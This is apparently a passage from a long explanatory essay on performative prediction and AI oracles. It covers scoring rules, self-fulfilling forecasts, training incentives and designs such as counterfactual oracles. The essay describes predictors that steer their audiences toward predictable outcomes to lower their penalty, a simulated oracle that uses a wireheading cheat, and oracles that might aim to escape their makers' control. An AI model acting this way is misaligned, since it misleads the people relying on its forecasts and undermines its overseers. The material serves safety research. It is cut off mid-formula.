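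To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated predictors whose forecasts affect the event's probability linearly. For two outcomes, they tried slopes from 0 to 1 and self-consistent forecasts from 0% to 100%. Up to a slope of 0.5, some predictors' errors reached the theoretical limit. For example, if a forecast of p gives the event a probability of 0.2 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast is 33%, but the predictor scores best by reporting 0%, which gives the event a 20% chance. At steeper slopes the largest error falls, because the event's probability nearly matches the forecast, and the forecast can't go below 0% or above 100%.

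The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This rule distorts forecasts less than the squared penalty does, with a largest error of about 0.22 times the slope instead of 0.5 times. For the first concert, a predictor under this rule announces about 18%, and the true chance is about 29%. The predictor never announces 0% for something that might happen, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. The paper notes that the rule matters in practice because it corresponds to the loss developers use to train large language models.

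For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions and discarded 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. They measured error by squaring the gap between the reported and actual probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. The average error was 0.10, about what a forecaster gets by overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.04 and 0.14. On average, the reports were 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast.

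The strength of the influence was only weakly correlated with the error (0.31). The position of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. The audiences were artificial and their reactions were linear, so we can't use the averages to estimate how much a real oracle would distort its forecasts. But large errors did not depend on a carefully chosen example.

### Four oracles facing the same audience

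Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the donor's cheque, compared four designs on a response function he built to bring out their differences. At each turn the oracle names a number x between −5 and 5, a result y follows, and the penalty is (x − y)². The result is random, and its average and spread both depend on x. The expected penalty is therefore the squared gap between x and the average result, which measures error, plus the variance of the result, which measures unpredictability.

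Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are self-consistent, meaning that the average result equals the forecast. At −2 the variance is 1, so the penalty is 1, while at 4 the penalty is 16. A forecast of −2.5 is wrong by half a unit, but its penalty is only 0.25 because the result has no spread. Armstrong also included a tiny region around 2.5 where the oracle gets a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking a human, which researchers call wireheading.

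| Design | How it picks a number | Where it settles | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | Averages all past results | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Allows for its influence, 11 numbers available | Tests each whole number, keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Allows for its influence, 101 numbers available | Tests every tenth, keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
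| Learns only from turns when its output is erased | Averages the results of those turns | 1 | 0, apart from random spread |

Armstrong ran each of the first two designs 1,000 times, for 10,000 turns per run. The first design does worse after it has finished learning than early on. In most runs it settles on the self-consistent forecast that has a very unpredictable result, and in the rest its forecast drifts down to the limit of −5. It updates towards the results it has observed and never compares forecasts by their expected penalty.

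Under the second design, a true forecast of −2 and a false forecast of −3 get the same penalty, because the true one has no error and a variance of 1, while the false one is wrong by 1 and has no variance. Chance differences in the first 1,000 turns determine which one the design adopts. The third design has ten times as many numbers to choose from. It finds the better compromise at −2.5, but it also finds the cheat and uses it for the rest of the run, so in this example a more thorough search leads to a better score but a useless forecast.

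In the fourth design, the oracle's number is replaced with zero on one turn in ten, before it can affect anything. The oracle learns only from those turns, so the cheat can't improve the score it learns from. Its answer of 1 correctly predicts what happens if the forecast has no effect, and isn't meant to predict what happens after people read it.

### Should accuracy come from changing the facts?

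Philosophers reached the same problem by asking what it is rational to believe. Some hold that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and they measure it with penalties like the squared one. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves tested this view on beliefs that affect their own truth. In a case called Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed.

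Here f(p) = p, so the error is zero whatever he believes. The expected penalty comes only from unpredictability and equals p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0 and 1. Greaves had two conflicting intuitions about the case. One favors certainty, because it guarantees that his belief matches the facts, even if he is certain he will fall. The other is that no degree of belief seems irrational, since each matches his chances equally well.

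Konek and Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that the two pulls come from evaluating different things. A state of belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, while the act of coming to believe something is good, like any act, to the extent that it brings about what the person wants. They base this distinction on Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective. In Leap, every degree of belief is rational as a state, but the best act for someone who wants only accuracy is to adopt 0 or 1.

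They argue that only the assessment of states concerns the rationality of belief. Someone who adopts a belief for its effects is making a practical choice, whether she wants more accurate beliefs or an apple pie. Building a particle collider would make people's beliefs more accurate, but failing to build one doesn't make anyone's beliefs irrational. They compare this to a man who wants his birthday present to match his partner's wishes. He can learn what she wants, or he can buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a better match, but it is a poor way to choose a present.

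The temptation is stronger in another of Greaves's cases. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her total expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that no child is in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child but can be exactly right about the other ten, so her penalty is 1. Greaves argued that views based on accuracy imply Emily should convince herself of this. Konek and Levinstein answer that doing so is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but that it would leave Emily in an irrational state, because she would know that different beliefs fitted the world better than her own.

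This distinction fits the two kinds of predictor well. A consistency filter accepts a forecast if, once people have heard it, no other forecast would fit the facts better, which is how Konek and Levinstein assess states. A score-maximising predictor assesses announcements by the accuracy they produce, which Konek and Levinstein treat as a practical matter. Their theory has the same gap as the filter, since it permits every degree of belief in Leap and gives the man no way to choose among them. They accept that it covers where to be, "not what to do". An oracle that has to announce a forecast therefore also needs a rule for choosing among those the filter accepts.

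The predictor's forecast for the concert is unreliable. It gives a sell-out a 0% chance when one concert in five will sell out, which leaves people worse informed than the honest 40% would have. This is a problem even if the oracle's makers might not mind a forecast that helped to make itself true, because they would still want it to be reliable.

### A preference about futures or about scores?

This predictor gets a mixed result on the tests of preference. Its choices among forecasts form an ordering, since it always chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty. Rewording the question makes no difference under the squared penalty, because a forecast of a 5% chance of success receives the same penalty as a forecast of a 95% chance of failure. But the ordering doesn't rank the founder's success against her failure. As with the road agency's filter, no utilities for the two outcomes could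 explain the choices, since the predictor ranks a 5% chance and a 95% chance of success equally, and a 31% chance below both.

The predictor also fails to report what it believes, but the direction of its error depends on the audience. If a more popular concert has f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 60%, but the predictor announces 100%, which raises the chance to 80%. It pushes one concert towards empty seats and the other towards a full house. Neither forecast lowers its expected score, so by that measure it isn't sacrificing accuracy for a favoured outcome.

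Anscombe counts an action as intentional if the question "Why?" can be answered with a reason for acting. The predictor announced 0% rather than 40% because fewer people will then book, which makes the result easier to predict. That is a reason for acting, not evidence that the concert won't sell out, since the predictor expects a 20% chance that it will. By Anscombe's test, then, the announcement expresses an intention.

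A judge could discover this from a few dozen concerts if the audience responds strongly to the forecast. With the weaker response, the forecast and the true chance differ by only about one percentage point, and she would need more than 7,000 similar concerts to be reasonably confident of the gap. If she can read the predictor's code, it is quicker to check there whether the predictor recalculates the chance of the event for each candidate forecast and uses that chance when comparing scores. A score-maximising predictor does this, but one that revises its forecast step by step doesn't.

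The procedure of Kenton and colleagues suggests a way to test whether the predictor prefers a predictable world for its own sake or only for a better score, by cutting the link between predictability and score. Suppose a tester uses many similar concerts to estimate the true chance after each announcement, then removes the part of the penalty that comes from unpredictability. If the predictor is then penalised only for its error, it announces 40% and does not steer the audience, which shows that it preferred predictable concerts as a means to a better score.

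The founder's case supports this reading. Since 0% and 100% tie, the predictor could choose between them by tossing a coin. The founder's overall chance of success would then be 50%, as uncertain as possible for anyone who hasn't heard the announcement, but the expected penalty would still be 0.05. A low penalty therefore requires the outcome to be predictable after the announcement, but not before it.

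As with the match objective, choosing a forecast for its score amounts to a preference over futures only if a future includes the forecast as well as the event. The predictor favours predictable events only because they help it score well. But if it aims for a high total score over many later forecasts, it favours calm markets over turbulent ones, whoever reads its forecasts.

Whether a forecast was chosen for its score matters more to the designer than to the people affected. If a predictor causes a bank to fail because the failure was easy to predict, the bank's customers are affected just as they would be by any other failure. But if the predictor favors predictable outcomes only because of how it is scored, the designer can remove that preference by changing the scoring. This would not work on an oracle programmed to pick the true forecast with the best chance of success, since its preference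 for success doesn't depend on a score.

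## Check whether training rewards influence

Training can favour influence even if the predictor's code never calculates how its forecasts affect its score. Suppose a company releases ten versions of a concert predictor and keeps only the one with the best record. None of the ten calculates how its forecasts affect ticket sales, but the one the company keeps may be the version whose errors happened to make sales easier to predict. A judge who only reads the code will miss this, so she also needs to know how the designers arrived at that code, including whether they used the results of released forecasts.

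Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a candidate predictor for what its released forecasts bring about. The judge can check this by tracing every route through which an outcome could get back into the training.

### Tracing the routes

Machine learning researchers call a forecast "performative" if it affects what it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt began this line of research with a 2020 paper. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% if nobody announces a forecast, and announcing a chance p of heads changes it to f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p.

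A predictor that learns only from tosses made before anyone announced forecasts will predict 70%. Announcing that forecast raises the chance to 74%, so the forecast is slightly too low. But the training can't have rewarded influence, because every toss in the data happened before the predictor existed.

Suppose the designers now retrain the predictor on the tosses that followed the 70% forecast. The new predictor forecasts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. Further rounds bring the forecast to 75%, where it stays. The data now contain the effects of earlier forecasts, but each round treats the latest tosses as fixed and fits the forecast to them, so the predictor gets no credit for having changed the coin.

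In practice, designers usually train a model in many small steps. At each step the software calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as a parameter changes, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty. If the forecast p is itself the parameter and the penalty is the squared one, the full gradient is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The first term comes from the forecast's error. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the coin, and this is the part that rewards influence. At 75% the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so training with the full gradient keeps raising the forecast until it reaches about 83%.

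Designers can block the second term by telling the software to treat the outcome as a fixed number, which programmers call a stop-gradient. Often they don't need to, because the outcome reaches the software as an entry in a file, with no formula connecting it to the forecast. The second term appears only if someone supplies such a formula, for instance by simulating the audience. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers who know the audience well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without releasing anything. So the judge should ask whether training includes a simulated audience and whether gradients pass through it.

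Choosing among finished versions by their results after release can reward influence without any formula. In the first concert example, the honest forecast of 40% had an expected penalty of 0.24, and the false forecast of 0% had one of 0.20. If a company tried one version that gave each forecast, on about 400 concerts per version, the gap would be roughly twice its standard error, and the company would probably keep the version that gave the false forecast. Blocking gradients while training both versions would not prevent this.

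| How the coin predictor learns | Forecast | Chance of heads after it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tosses made before any forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| By retraining, or with blocked gradients | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| With gradients through the forecast's effect, or by choosing the version that does best after release | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

As with the two concerts, training that rewards influence doesn't give the predictor a general preference for either outcome. If a coin were equally biased towards tails, the predictor would overstate tails.

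### Stable and optimal predictors

The 2020 paper has names for the last two rows. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have done better on the data that it brought about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty once its effects are counted, which is what a score-maximising predictor aims for. Let L(r, q) be the expected penalty for a forecast r when the event has probability q. A forecast p is stable if r = p minimises

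L(r, f(p)),

with f(p) held fixed while r varies. It is optimal if it minimises

L(p, f(p)),

where changing the forecast also changes the probability.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, L(r, q) is lowest when r = q, so a single forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning p = f(p). Retraining and blocked gradients therefore tend toward self-consistent forecasts, because they can settle only where training on the latest data would not change the forecast. A model too crude to treat each case separately can still be stable without being right about every case.

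Stability and optimality also require different evidence. Stability is about hindsight, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) puts it, so a judge can check it from one predictor's record by asking whether another predictor would have fitted that record better. Perdomo describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality the data it induces cannot refute. Optimality involves a comparison with the data that other predictions would have produced, so to check it the judge would have to know how people would have reacted to every alternative.

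Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum typically more desirable because it has the lowest penalty. For anyone worried about oracles, it is the worse of the two, because a predictor reaches it by being rewarded for its influence. The choice matters little if the audience barely reacts to the forecast. The 2020 paper proves that all stable and optimal models lie close together, given a suitable measure of error and a sufficiently smooth response. But in the concert example, where the slope was 0.5, the stable and optimal forecasts were 40 percentage points apart.

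Stable forecasts can still take the world a long way from where it started. A commenter on LessWrong described a predictor that announces either A or B, choosing at random according to how often each has occurred. A happens 99% of the time when announced, and B always does. Suppose both occur equally often at first and the designers retrain the predictor after each round on the latest outcomes. The share of A falls to 99% of its previous value every round, reaching 18% after a hundred rounds, and eventually the predictor announces only B. It was never rewarded for B, and it would have moved toward A if B had been the slightly less reliable announcement. By checking for rewards, the judge can learn whether training gave the predictor a reason to seek influence, but she also has to follow the retraining to learn where the forecasts are heading.

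### The hidden-incentive experiments of 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests of whether a change in the training method can make a predictor start influencing its own data, even if the penalty stays the same. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learner would never learn that behaviour at more than chance levels, even with unlimited training. A predictor may therefore behave well only because its training method happens to hide an incentive to influence its data.

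In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 and removes 1, for a total of about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it does this.

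Learners trained with ordinary gradient steps passed. The gradient for the second prediction depends on its error against the second number at the same step, so on average it pulls the prediction towards zero. The benefit of using that prediction to gain influence comes one step later, as a lower penalty for the other prediction, and the gradient doesn't include that effect.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the size of each learning step. The ranking used each learner's penalty on the last step of the interval. A learner that had just predicted more than 0.5 for the second number had an advantage on that step, so selection could favour it even while its own gradients pushed it away from such predictions. With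 this selection added, the learners could fail at high rates.

A second test used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent played each round against its own past self. Cooperating would help it in the next round, but the researchers had set it to value only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Simple learners always defected, but population-based training and Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, sometimes led to cooperation. So setting a learner to value only the current reward may not be enough to stop it from acting in ways that increase later rewards.

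Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that if a learner made one copy more predictable, a different learner would benefit. This worked in both tests but not well in a simulated news service, where recommenders with population-based training had changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than the others had. The researchers add that human ratings can create the same problem, because a system can improve its ratings by changing what people like.

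These experiments used small learners in settings designed to reward influence, so we can't infer from them how often a large language model would acquire such an incentive. They do show that, besides examining the penalty and the gradients, the judge needs to know who or what chose among the learners, and by which results.

### What past data leave open

If the designers train once on a fixed archive and never choose among versions by their results after release, training can't reward influence in any of these ways. But in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data that its own forecasts never affected. Such data still can't determine how the oracle will treat its influence once people start listening to it.

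Suppose the road agency trains a predictor on data from Fridays before it published any forecasts. After release, the predictor might forecast as if nobody would hear it and give 70%, or it might allow for the drivers' reaction and give 50%. Both methods give identical answers on that data, so their training scores can't distinguish them.

More worrying rules would fit the archive equally well. An oracle might aim for the largest total accuracy over its lifetime rather than for accuracy in each forecast. According to Rubi and Johannes, it could best achieve this by bringing about a rapid stream of easy questions. An oracle that minimised its total error would try to avoid further questions altogether. An oracle might also try to use later forecasts to make an old one come true. The archive offers no opportunity to do any of these things, so all these oracles would have perfect records there.

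The essay offers a reason to expect honest forecasts. An oracle that simply reports its estimates and one that maximises its score both have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximising oracle needs an extra calculation that never improves its score on the archive. If training tends to produce the simpler of two programs that fit equally well, it should produce the honest one. But Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores every connection between its forecasts and the world is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make this more likely.

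John Maxwell was more optimistic about the default. He argued that a predictor need not model itself as the source of its forecasts. Learning software treats data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world may include a machine on a desk that issues forecasts, but nothing that identifies the machine as itself. Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who, before publishing a column, checks whether it would move the market and then looks for one that would stay true. This check is an extra procedure that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

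Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a predictor could still go wrong. One reader imagined a predictor that believes the machine on the desk always issues whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. People who expect to lose their records take less care of them and buy more paper, and so more paperclips. The predictor therefore concludes that the machine will announce the lowest self-consistent probability, and that the records will then survive with that probability. It reports this number, and both the forecast and its belief about the machine turn out to be correct. The predictor does not value paperclips, but its belief has the same effect as a preference for them. Its forecasts would keep favouring paperclips when the audience or the question changed, so by the adaptation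 test it would appear to value them.

Maxwell later described other ways, besides the chain of simulated predictors, that self-fulfilling forecasts could arise without self-recognition. Suppose a predictor works by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is plausible, and it knows of a machine whose forecasts always come true. In the first draft, the machine gives the bank a 40% chance of failure, depositors panic and the bank almost certainly fails. This conflicts with the machine's record, so the predictor changes the machine's forecast to 95%, which makes the story consistent. Maxwell conceded that this wouldn't always happen, because correcting one part of a story may spoil another. More simply, the operators could ask the same question repeatedly. If each new forecast takes the previous one into account, the answers may settle on a self-consistent forecast.

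Another reader objected that training will favour predictors that find self-consistent forecasts, because they will be more accurate. The reader meant a predictor that makes live forecasts and learns from what follows, whereas Maxwell meant one that learns from a fixed file. The reader added that a company might set up live training believing it was ordinary training on known answers, when it was in fact closer to learning from rewards. How close it is depends on the method. Live training with blocked gradients rewards forecasts that match the outcome, while live trial and error also rewards forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict.

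A capable model might discover its influence without any reward. If its data describe AI forecasters and the people who consult them, it could infer that its own output is one of those forecasts. One of Maxwell's critics thought that training would encourage this, because a predictor that has to model itself anyway would be simpler if it reused its forecasting machinery to do so. Maxwell replied that a file-compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. The critic answered that modern models learn almost all their forecasting machinery in training, so reusing it does make the model simpler.

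The critic's point seems stronger for large models, but it shows only that such a model may have knowledge of its influence. An honest oracle needs this knowledge too, since the road agency couldn't have arrived at 50% without it. To exploit its influence, the model would also have to choose forecasts by their results. Training on an archive neither rewards nor penalizes that choice. Krueger and colleagues likewise caution that removing an incentive for a behaviour isn't the same as prohibiting it.

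### A formal test of the training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that relies on this difference between predicting consequences and choosing forecasts for their consequences. Their predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some initial probabilities and a fixed body of records. It may learn what would happen if someone announced a given forecast, but no training signal may flow back to it through that announcement. The designers also may not use the consequences of release, real or predicted, to adjust the predictor or choose among its saved versions.

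The designers may add later outcomes to the records for a new training run. Each run would then meet the rule, but this reopens the retraining route between runs. A successor would learn from a world that the first predictor's forecasts had changed, as in the example of A and B.

Because a rule about explicit signals might miss an indirect reward, Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider every way of shuffling possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the initial probabilities. For example, a shuffle might exchange heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after release, along with everything that depends on the toss. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the predictor gives to y if x is true, and let σy be the statement that y turns into after the shuffle σ. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such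 shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The training objective J, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, must satisfy J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor with its answers shuffled in this way. An objective that gave extra credit for causing heads would fail, since exchanging heads and tails would change the credit. Training must also be as likely to move from one predictor to another as from the shuffled version of the first to the shuffled version of the second. The predictors along the way don't each have to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

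One of the paper's examples shows what the condition excludes. A marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. If an invariant predictor announces 60% at position 3, the mirror symmetry requires it to announce 40% at position −3. It therefore can't steer the marker towards position 5 from both positions, which would take a forecast above 50% at each. It can still steer towards 0 by announcing 40% at 3 and 60% at −3, because 0 is its own mirror image.

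How much protection the condition gives depends on the world's symmetries. If the bank's failure and survival aren't equally likely to begin with, no allowed shuffle can simply swap them. Bengio and colleagues rely on finer shuffles of future chance events, but they leave open how much protection these give in practice. They also say that the condition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour. They suggest a stop-gradient as one way to meet the simpler rule. It keeps errors about the future from changing the predictor's explanations of the past, but they haven't shown that it satisfies the formal condition.

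### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues assume that a safeguard withholds any forecast whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the risk of some specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this safeguard would still raise the log-odds of the harm, a measure of how likely it is, by more than a limit that the designers set. They prove that at every step of training

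chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar training penalties. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors' settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

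The proof is that the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the share across all bands can't exceed C × R either. How low this bound is depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but don't measure either one.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a safeguard for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. For all of that harm to happen, the predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters greatly to the estimate, because a single flaw that made a predictor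 underestimate every psychological risk could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues answer that widespread errors tend to put a predictor in a different band. But R is the largest fraction in any band, so that band counts too. An appendix refines the bound band by band.

The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only if being dangerous happened to be linked to something it does reward, such as accuracy. This is plausible, but it rests on the absence of a training incentive, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

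The bound is meant for harms that a single mistaken forecast is unlikely to cause. But the 95% forecast was enough to ruin the bank by itself, and it was correct once announced. Consequence-invariant training gives the predictor no reason to favour 95% over 2%, so in this design a separate, audited program chooses between them at release.

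## Ways to take the choice away from the predictor

A separate program that chooses between 2% and 95% takes the choice away from the predictor, but someone has to write that program and decide what it should look for. Researchers have also proposed grading the predictor only on answers that nobody reads, asking it what would follow from each possible reaction, and having it report a range of probabilities instead of one. All of these methods give up some information, and most leave the choice to a designer or a reader.

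### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the design behind Armstrong's simulated oracle that learned only from turns on which nobody saw its output. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, aims to escape its makers' control, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it.

The oracle writes down an answer, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system instead stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

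The design works only if an erased answer has no effect on the event. For every answer p, we need

P(event | erasure, answer p) = P(event | erasure) = b,

where b is the no-report baseline. If ε is the chance of an erasure and the automatic system uses the squared penalty, the oracle expects to pay

ε[(p − b)² + b(1 − b)].

The second term, the penalty for unpredictability, doesn't depend on p, so even a score-maximising predictor can raise its score only by reducing its error, and it does best by answering b. Manipulating readers can't raise its score either, because the score is already fixed at zero by the time they read the answer. The answer is therefore a counterfactual forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

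Such a forecast would have helped the charity whose donor always gave £1 less than predicted. The only accurate prediction was zero, but a counterfactual oracle would predict the £1,000,000 on the original cheque. The donor would then give £999,999, and the forecast would be wrong by only £1. At the dam, a counterfactual oracle limited to plain statements would predict that the dam will fail, because it has a 70% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. The engineers would then strengthen the dam, and the prediction would probably turn out false.

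A counterfactual forecast is less useful to the founder. Her chance would be 40% if no forecast were reported, so the oracle answers 40%, but once she and her investors have read this, her chance is only about 31%. Heitzig therefore objects that such forecasts describe a world their readers aren't in. This seems right for readers who want to know what to expect, but a counterfactual forecast is more useful to readers looking for dangers to prevent, because it describes what will happen if they don't react.

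An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same gap. A small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If a prediction was erased, the company earned its baseline profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network would predict 6, but the company would earn 7.8 once investors saw the prediction. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct.

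The method also limits which questions people can ask the oracle. Someone must be able to find out the correct answer even when the oracle's answer was erased before anyone read it. Doctors who ask whether a treatment will work, for example, have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer. And because the oracle learns only from erasures, it learns slowly if they are rare. In the design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses to work out its answer, so its forecasts are only as good as that model.

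Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the oracle needed a reward, and Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it does not. A program that predicts the next item in a series can receive a special marker after each erasure. It then makes every forecast as if the marker had just appeared. Armstrong suggested also getting a forecast without the marker, and using the gap between the two to estimate how manipulative a forecast might be. For the founder the gap is at least 30 points. But a gap of zero doesn't show that the audience ignores forecasts. The first concert had a 40% chance of selling out both with no forecast and after a forecast of 40%, yet a forecast of 0% would have halved that chance.

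### When an erased answer still has company

The independence condition can fail if other oracles are answering the same question. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle for the founder's investors, and each erases 1% of its answers at random. When one company erases an answer, investors can still read the other's 99 times in 100. Each oracle therefore learns to predict what happens after people read its rival's forecast. If investors react to one forecast as they would to two identical ones, both forecasts fall from 40% to about 31%, then keep falling until they settle just under 11%. Neither oracle has an incentive to manipulate anyone, but together they repeat the revisions that led a single oracle to 10%.

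A commenter on an essay by Wei Dai who raised this problem noted that the companies could avoid it by sharing their random numbers, so that all the answers disappear together, but this requires rivals to cooperate. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned operators not to question a second oracle after the first one's answer was erased, because the first might then forecast the effects of the second's answer.

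*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) compares the design to ordinary training on examples with known answers, except that a random draw picks the examples after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't behave well on the graded questions and badly on the others. Dai lists several dangers that remain. For example, the oracle might foresee that a hostile government or AI system will one day control its grades, and give answers that suit that government or system.

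In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner questioned the independence condition because a physical machine computes the grade, and a clever enough oracle might interfere with the machine. Dai first replied that storing the answer in protected memory and comparing it with the outcome by a simple formula would make this much less likely. He later concluded that the designers would need an oracle that ignores its influence on the outcome even when it has some, and that this was "a rather unnatural kind of agent" to aim for.

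If the condition holds, the oracle has no choice left to make. The designers have decided that silence is the right comparison, and the readers have to work out for themselves how the answer will change things.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. To find questions where this choice is harmless, Armstrong and O'Rourke check whether the best answer changes when people read it instead of the oracle staying silent. Suppose the list for the bank contains only "will survive" and "will fail". For the original bank, "will survive" is best in both cases. For the weaker bank, which fails 10% of the time even if depositors stay calm, "will survive" is best if the oracle stays silent, but "will fail" is more likely to come true once announced. Designers should therefore not ask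 this kind of oracle about the weaker bank.

### A separate forecast for each action

A forecast usually affects an event through what people do after reading it, so we can ask the oracle how likely the event is given each thing they might do. For example, the oracle could give the bank a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they rush to withdraw. Both figures are correct whether or not anyone reads them.

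*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct, because officials respond to a high forecast by preventing the cases, and cases surge if the forecast is too low to make them act. But the predictor can correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it, and officials can then choose distancing.

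The paper also shows that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist if and only if the forecast adds no information about the outcome once we know the action. This condition fails if the forecast can also affect the outcome in some way other than through the action. For example, if a bleak forecast makes the founder work less hard, her chance depends on the forecast even when we know how much her investors provided.

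It can also fail because of a hidden common cause. Suppose investors hold back either because the forecast is bleak or because they have heard privately that the product is faulty. If they hold back despite a cheerful forecast, a fault is the more likely explanation. The chance of success given that investors hold back therefore depends on what the oracle forecast, even if the forecast affects only their decision.

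Even where the condition holds, the oracle may not report the correct figures. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts from a single expert and the best decision. In their example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expert's expected squared penalty is 0.25. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested. The expert is then scored only on its correct forecast of 25% for the worse action, and its expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

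Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a case where this would lead to more deaths. A hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. If a score-maximising predictor is asked for a single number, it announces exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care. If it is asked for their chance of dying both without the care and with it, it announces 90% without and something higher with, which makes the care look harmful. The patients again get no extra care, and the predictor gets a penalty of 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get for answering honestly.

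### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the squared penalty, the first one's penalty minus the second one's is, on average,

(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²,

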